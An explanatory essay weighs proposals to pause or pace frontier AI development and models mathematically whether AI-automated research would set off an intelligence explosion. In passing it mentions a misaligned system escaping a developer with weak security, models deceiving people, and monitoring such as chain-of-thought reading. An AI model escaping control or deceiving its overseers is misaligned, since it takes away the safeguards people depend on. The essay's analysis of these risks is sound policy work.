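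A later pause would begin when AI reached roughly human-level research ability. Developers would hold off on building anything more capable while that AI did safety research, trying to stay in what Carlsmith calls the sweet spot.

Other proposals require evidence of safety before each step in development. A safety case is a written argument, backed by test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman says OpenAI now writes a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

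A stop of this kind could last a week, or indefinitely if the evidence never arrived. Much depends on how demanding the standard is and who applies it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also judges its own evidence, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

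Under a speed limit, development would continue, but no faster than a set rate. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* now urges governments to develop such limits, along with the ability to shut down dangerous research experiments. A single company could also adopt a speed limit. In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, the company works out how fast it can advance safely with its present procedures and promises to go no faster, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. That exception could undo the promise, because a company can easily persuade itself that its rivals are careless.

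More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The world currently "lacks" such tools (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories want the option to slow down later, but the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

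Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and says companies must slow down. He would like an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He first wants outside evaluators working in each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. But he doesn't want training to stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman also says pacing doesn't mean stopping.

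### Why safety work needs calendar time

All these proposals assume that some safety work can't go much faster, however many researchers do it. Suppose a team wants to find out which stage of training gives a model an unwanted goal. Each experiment takes four months, three to train a large model and one for people to study the results and choose the next experiment. If AI goes from human-level research to superintelligence in six months, the team can finish only one experiment. A one-year pause at the start would give the team time for four.

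Automated researchers could shorten this schedule, but perhaps not by enough. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts it will help enough to match the full potential acceleration in pre-training. If he is right, moving automated researchers to alignment would reduce the need for a pause but not remove it.

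Governments and the public need time too. Amodei thinks society must have a say in how people use AI, and he complains in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that laws can be slow to pass while AI advances very quickly. During an intelligence explosion, a legislature might still be debating one generation of systems when a far more capable one appeared.

Some evidence suggests that even a short delay helps. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

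Those were problems engineers already knew how to fix. Time is less certain to help with problems nobody yet knows how to solve, such as training models for tasks that are hard to judge, where Leike's team made little progress in 2025. A year's pause might therefore bring much better security but only a slightly better understanding of how models form goals. That could still be worthwhile, because a developer with poor security might be unable to stop a misaligned system from escaping or a rival from stealing it.

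### When a pause is worth most

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time for much. Models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

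The same reasoning suggests that a pause would do even more good just before an explosion, or early in one. Suppose automated researchers make alignment work four times as fast, and a result is four times as likely to apply to superintelligence if it comes from the newest systems. A month's pause would do as much good as a 16-month pause before those systems existed. If both factors were two, it would equal only four months. A month's pause would do more good than an earlier year-long pause only if the two factors multiplied to more than 12, which is plausible during an explosion but far from certain.

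Waiting also lets people see the dangers for themselves. Amodei cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for deciding that the industry must slow down. After a similar warning during an intelligence explosion, governments might accept sacrifices they would refuse today.

The timing of a pause matters most if developers can stop only for a limited time. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. If every country agreed to stop until the problem was solved, nobody would need to save the pause for the most useful month.

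Waiting for the best moment is also risky, because developers may not recognise it. Pachocki's evidence comes from the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI tracks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that the company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Nobody knew in advance that these abilities would appear at those scores. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

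A developer that waited for a warning of danger could stop too late. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree in advance on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Developers could then stop at the agreed limit even if their tests hadn't found anything wrong.

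*Pacing the Frontier* recognises that a later pause also needs early preparation. Governments can't invent the tools for a pause, negotiate its terms and start it within a month.

### What waiting would cost

Every pause delays whatever good the next systems would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

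About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over eight billion. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. By this rough comparison, which counts only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

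Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent would therefore favour a year's pause if it removed about a fourteenth of that risk. If they put the risk at half a per cent, they would oppose the pause on this measure even if it removed the risk completely. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would harm them very little. A realistic estimate of the benefits would also strengthen it, because even the best medicine takes time to reach patients, and under most of these proposals people could keep using existing AI for medical research during the pause.

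Amodei also objects that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first objection seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it couldn't be.

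Mowshowitz is right to separate whether a pause is feasible from whether it is desirable. The risk that rivals would break an agreement affects feasibility, but it doesn't show that a pause everyone kept to would be undesirable. To show that, Amodei has to rely on his other two arguments, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely.

### Chips that pile up

Factories would keep making chips while developers paused their training runs. If the compute available for one run kept growing fourfold a year, a developer could train its next model with 16 times as much compute as its last after a two-year pause. If researchers also kept tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, effective compute would grow 144-fold. The developer could then make two years of progress in a single training run, without testing the systems it skipped. Any intelligence explosion that followed could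 also be faster, because the larger stock of chips would support many more automated researchers.

This build-up, often called a hardware overhang, is a good reason to end a long pause gradually. Suppose an agreement allowed each new model to use at most four times the effective compute of the last. Developers would need four training runs to use up a 144-fold build-up. If each model took three months to train and three more to test, this would take two years, and people could study every system along the way.

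Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models, although demand for existing models could keep chip sales high. Developers could run safety experiments on some of the spare chips.

The problem is much smaller for a short pause. If available compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months but rises by only about 12 per cent in one month. Few chips would accumulate during a one-month pause just before an explosion, while many could accumulate during a two-year pause starting today. This is another argument for saving a limited pause until it is most useful.

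### Why limits on chips may not be enough

Governments can find large data centres more easily than new algorithms, so many plans for a pause start with limits on chips or training compute. But the software feedback loop needs no new chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a government would have to lower a limit of 100 units of training compute to about 33 to keep capability constant. If algorithms improved ten times as fast during an explosion, it would have to cut the limit by two-thirds about every five weeks.

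A limit on chips could slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments. How much it would slow research depends on whether automated researchers could make up for running fewer experiments, which is one of the main disputes about the intelligence explosion. A government that relied on chip limits alone would be assuming that automated researchers couldn't do this.

This is why the draft agreement from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute covers research as well as training. Pachocki's perplexity limits also have the advantage of accounting for better algorithms, which lower a model's perplexity even without more compute. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who for this reason calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

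But perplexity measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of it. Scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which data it uses, so developers would need a common test before they could share a limit.

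Waiting periods would slow the feedback loop more directly. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors, though Reuters reports that Anthropic has committed to only 14. Suppose three successive models would otherwise take six weeks, three weeks and ten days to develop, a total of about ten and a half weeks. A 14-day wait before each would extend the total to about 16 weeks, and a 90-day wait to about 49.

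A rule requiring a fixed wait before each new model can help develop the next would slow a fast development cycle far more than a slow one. A 90-day wait would lengthen a one-year cycle by at most a quarter, but it could make a ten-day cycle ten times as long. The actual slowdown could be smaller, because older models could keep improving the next system during the wait. The rule would also have to cover large post-training updates, or a company could keep improving one model without ever calling it new.

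## Whether gains in research ability outrun diminishing returns

How much a developer needs a waiting period, or any other limit on the pace of research, depends on whether AI-driven research would keep speeding up without one. Better AI is better at finding improvements, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists have compared these two effects in other industries for decades, and their method reduces much of the dispute to the value of one number.

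### The growth law

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, where it can take this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^lambda / A^beta

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. Lambda is the parallel-work exponent, so if lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of A. Beta measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If beta is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

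For efficiency (A) to grow at a steady rate, research effort (R) has to grow fast enough that R^lambda rises as fast as A^beta. Each doubling of research effort then brings lambda/beta doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, r. Strictly, r is the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort. In farming and semiconductors, progress has stayed steady only because research effort kept growing.

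Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(lambda − beta)

If lambda is larger than beta, r is above 1, and A grows faster as it gets larger. If beta is larger, r is below 1 and growth slows down.

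For example, suppose lambda is 1 and r is 1.2. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers, which would double the growth rate, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which cuts that doubled rate by 44 per cent. Growth is then 12 per cent faster than before, and the next doubling takes 11 per cent less time. If r is 0.7, the harder ideas cut the doubled rate by 63 per cent, and the next doubling takes 35 per cent longer.

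The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took three months.

| r | Ten doublings if lambda is 1 | Ten doublings if lambda is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 160 months | 46 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, which would take a little over six years at the recent pace of tripling every year. For a given r, a low lambda makes the doubling times more similar to one another, because extra researchers change the pace less, so an explosion gathers speed more slowly and a slowdown takes longer to set in.

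Progress can start fast even if it later slows. With r at 0.7 and lambda at 1, the first four doublings take 20 months, compared with 30 at the recent pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a similar example in which the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slows substantially. If r is 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

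### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any research by comparing how fast a field's algorithms improved with how fast its research effort grew. Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
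| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, the closest of these fields to today's leading AI, but the 5th to 95th percentiles there run from 0.8 to 2.4. With lambda at 1 and a first doubling of three months, ten doublings would take more than six years at the bottom of that range and about nine months at the top. The true uncertainty is wider, because a count of researchers doesn't reflect changes in their ability. The data also measure the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

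A rougher comparison covers algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of around 4. Forethought warns readers to treat this figure with particular caution. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of the research behind these improvements.

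Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. Counting gains from better ways of using a trained model, as well as from better training, might double r. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, might double it again. These adjustments give a range of 1 to 4 for recent progress. But researchers made that progress while their computing power was growing quickly, and they would probably make less progress with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

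That range leaves the question open. With lambda at 1 and a first doubling of three months, ten doublings would take ten months if r were 2 and 256 years if r were 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 also reflects their judgement about how to adjust the image recognition figure, so their simulation doesn't provide independent evidence that r is above 1.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a positive beta, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Even with r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before. An explosion only requires the supply of AI researchers to grow faster than the research gets harder.

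### What a million extra researchers would add

The historical estimates of r reflect lambda as it was while research fields were growing to thousands of people. Lambda could be lower for millions of copies of the same model, which would lower r. If beta is 0.25, a drop in lambda from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers r from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

Naam argues that models of an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments support. He compares the two at a hundred agents and then extrapolates to a billion, where the gap grows to orders of magnitude. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong. He also asks whether a larger team can solve harder problems, while lambda concerns how quickly research gets done. Much of AI research consists of separate experiments and small fixes, where speed alone would help, so his evidence counts most against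 an explosion that depends on major conceptual breakthroughs.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that tested how much agents could improve with more spending on the training speed of NanoGPT, a small language model that people already compete to train as fast as possible. Human work on the problem cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one narrow task, though it fits the view that agents quickly use up the easy ideas. To keep the loop going, each new generation of agents would have to find improvements that the previous generation couldn't find even with more searching.

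### A threshold for today's AI

The condition that r must be above 1 assumes that AI does all the research. People still do part of it, so Cunningham and colleagues use a version that can be applied to partial automation. It multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The loop sustains itself if:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

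In the simpler model, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by 1 per cent, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points in Epoch AI's data, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if research effort also doubles with each 4.5-point gain, or rises by roughly 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if the newer model had made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

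They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to grow nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

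The comparison suggests that the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, but every input is uncertain. The value of r depends on the 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, as Ho now thinks, and the other inputs stay the same, r is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent per point, which 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that growth would lower r and raise the threshold again.

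The method of estimating r also assumes steady growth, so it works least well when self-improvement starts to change the pace.

The least certain input is how much research effort rises as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only staff, who are one part of research effort, and it comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Mythos Preview. The 9 per cent figure, however, is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added much more than the earliest. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of better AI on research effort is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

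The link from algorithms to capability is better measured, but the estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Some algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips might gain less than 4.5 points from each doubling of efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to use spending to estimate the uncertain response. Past studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is worth as much to research as 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the weight of those copies in total research effort equals their share of research spending. By this method, running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of research spending for the loop to sustain itself. Companies publish almost no data on that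 share, so it is one of the most useful figures they could release.

### Why Naam thinks the loop is so much weaker

To sustain itself, the loop would have to be a little under twice as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Naam says it would have to become five to ten times as strong. Much of the gap between these figures could come from one assumption about the engineers' answers.

The estimate of 9 per cent treats a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in total research effort. But experiments also need chips, which don't run faster when staff become more productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total only about 1.6-fold. The estimate then falls to 3 per cent per ECI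 point, about a fifth of the threshold.

The engineers may also have overestimated their gains. If Claude made them only twice as productive, total research effort would have grown by about 26 per cent, and the loop would need to be almost eleven times as strong. These two assumptions about productivity cover Naam's whole range with the rest of the calculation unchanged. The spending method also gives a loop five to ten times too weak if AI researchers account for a tenth of research spending.

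OpenAI's models still need human help on short research tasks, which gives Naam reason to be cautious about reported gains. But his forecast isn't necessarily more accurate. The loop could strengthen quickly if AI took over more of the staff's work and also learned to get more from each experiment. A loop that is ten times too weak is far from the threshold, but Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit to a reported fourfold gain in just over a year.

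### Whether a faster pace would compound

In November 2026, after Cunningham and colleagues had made their calibration, METR found that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that, on a naive extrapolation, this could lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

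Progress can speed up even when the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is too weak to sustain itself, because each better model gives researchers another boost while the company also adds chips and staff.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity give a rough idea of how close Anthropic might be to a self-sustaining loop. According to The Indian Express, employees using its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. If r is 1 and these estimates are accurate, the loop would sustain itself if the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart. If staff account for only a third of research effort, the models would need to be less than 1.5 points apart.

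A loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose a training run divides its compute evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by slightly less than half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also describe low-level code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, so AI research can at most double its speed.

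*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's commentary on METR's assessment of Anthropic, emphasises that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence that the acceleration is not already fading, but outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that it could have helped competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

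### When weak loops reinforce each other

The calculations so far leave out the revenue from better AI and the chips that revenue buys. In an April 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out a condition for linked feedback loops to accelerate. They showed that loops too weak to accelerate separately can do so together.

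In a made-up example, a company has both a software loop and a chip loop, in which more chips bring in revenue that buys more chips. Each loop also helps the other, because better software earns money for chips and more chips allow more experiments. The table shows how much faster software improvements and chips would arrive if the company's stock of either grew by 1 per cent.

| Increase | Software improvements arrive | Chips arrive |
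|---|---|---|
| Software improves by 1% | 0.8% faster | 0.3% faster |
| Stock of chips grows by 1% | 0.3% faster | 0.8% faster |

Either loop would slow down if it ran alone, because a 1 per cent larger stock speeds up additions to it by only 0.8 per cent. But a 1 per cent larger stock of software or chips also speeds up additions to the other by 0.3 per cent. If both stocks grow by 1 per cent, additions to each speed up by 1.1 per cent, so the whole system accelerates. If the effect of each stock on the other were 0.1 per cent instead, the total would be only 0.9 per cent and growth would slow down.

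In the general case, the numbers form a matrix with a row and a column for each stock, including data and the chips that run AI researchers. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. In the example it is 1.1, which is the response when software and chips grow at the same rate. If the numbers are less symmetrical, one stock may have to grow faster than another, and the eigenvalue accounts for this.

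This makes self-sustaining growth much easier to reach. Suppose the software loop has 56 per cent of the strength it needs, as the estimate of 9 per cent per ECI point implies. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, investment could supply the rest if each extra ECI point raised the money available for training compute by about 7 per cent. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, so this requirement isn't extreme. But the companies get most of their money from investors, whose willingness to invest depends on much more than the latest model's score.

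The condition also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. Because chips and factories take so long to build, a combined loop could sustain itself and still need many years to become fast. The result is therefore better evidence that progress would eventually accelerate than that years of progress would happen within months. For an explosion that fast, the software loop would have to account for most of the acceleration, or at least speed up progress a great deal before fading.

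### The time around the loop

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately makes the researchers better at finding the next one. But a company may have to train a new model before it gets the full benefit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time", and it has to shrink rapidly towards zero for growth to reach infinity. If every generation takes at least three months, only a limited number fit into any period, however large the improvement from one to the next.

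Suppose r is 1.2, lambda is 1 and the first doubling would take three months if improvements took effect at once. Efficiency would then rise a thousandfold in 19 months and reach infinity after about 27. Now suppose research starts at the same speed, but better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers only once every three months, when a new model is ready. Efficiency then rises 1.7-fold in the first three-month period and 2.8-fold in the ninth. Growth is still faster than exponential, but the thousandfold gain takes about 27 months instead of 19, and efficiency never reaches infinity.

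The delay matters more when the loop is strong. With r at 3 and a first doubling of one month, a thousandfold gain would take less than three months if improvements took effect immediately. If a new model came only every three months, it would take nearly seven months.

Ord is therefore right that infinite growth is harder to achieve than the recent economic models suggest. But making six years of algorithmic progress, at the recent rate, in seven months would still be extremely fast, and so an intelligence explosion in the practical sense.

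Developers might also shorten each generation. Forethought suggests that they could use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use ten times as much effective compute for its next model and still finish in a third of the time. Repeating this could, in theory, push the generation time toward zero. A rule requiring developers to wait before using each new model to help build its successor would set a lower limit on the generation time. Growth could then still speed up, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

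## Whether compute, training time and data would hold the loop back

In the growth equation, research effort is a single quantity that doubles when a company can run twice as many AI researchers. But those researchers also need chips for experiments, time to train new models and data to train them on, and better algorithms don't automatically provide more of these.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

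The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company that can't run enough experiments can make up for it with more thinking. If it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and drivers, and adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

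Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5. Then:

research output = 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour)

If compute and labour are both 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 1/labour approaches zero and output approaches 2. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore at most double its research output, however many AI researchers it ran.

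The table shows output for other elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. At 0.8, multiplying labour by a million would initially make research 14 times as fast, enough to fit a year of algorithmic progress into a month. Aschenbrenner's guess that a millionfold increase in research effort would bring a tenfold speed-up fits an elasticity a little under 0.8. An elasticity below 1 can therefore allow a large jump in research speed, even though it makes lasting acceleration very unlikely.

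Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what lasting acceleration would require. If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition, but if it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improved. They find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

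When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, there is no ceiling on progress, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the cost of developing a model, r falls to a third, and Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would become 0.4. When Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made this adjustment in 2025, all their central estimates of r fell below 1.

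### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 observations, each recording one company's staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From these changes they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

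They then allowed for the possibility that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones. To do this, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments of that size a company could run. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

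The same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, but the leading model comes to need a hundred times as much of it, so a full-sized experiment costs ten times more. If a company then spends a larger share of its budget on compute, it could be replacing staff with cheaper compute, or it could be paying more for experiments it can't do without.

The data aren't good enough to show which of these explanations is right. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute that year. Cunningham and colleagues cite proportions similar to Epoch AI's for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. Using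 the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed a lot, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Both researchers later wrote a paper with Cunningham in which they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

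Epoch AI's 90 per cent figure shows that companies value experiments highly, but researchers might still manage with fewer. Human researchers may run many experiments partly because their time is scarce. AI researchers with plenty of time to think might choose experiments more carefully.

### Cheaper experiments

The main argument that a shortage of experiments would not hold the loop back is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought imagines algorithms efficient enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. As algorithms improved, the same chips could run more experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better scaffolding (the software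 that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), need few large experiments.

This reply works best if experiments can stay the same size while the leading models improve. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and of full training runs by the same factor. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the leading model, a company can run no more of them than before.

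Learning from small models doesn't fully solve this. A company that can test ideas at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-off gain. For further gains, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale ones. One of the newest models of an intelligence explosion, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers only the replacement of human labour by AI labour and leaves shortages of experimental compute to later research.

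### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Small experiments can also mislead researchers if the best ideas help only in large training runs. Ho's 2024 estimate implies that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this gain came from.

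The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach a set level of performance. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that the transformer replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was below a factor of 100.

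Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Switching to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for another factor of 3.7. These two changes made up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

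To show how strongly the choice of baseline affects measured progress, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that adopts a design twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer and then changes only the size of its training runs. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always exactly twice as efficient.

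The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, whose largest networks had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose this source of progress and might also overlook the next advance as important as the transformer, because its advantage could be too small to notice in an experiment that uses little compute.

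According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), r would halve from 1.2 to 0.6 if algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

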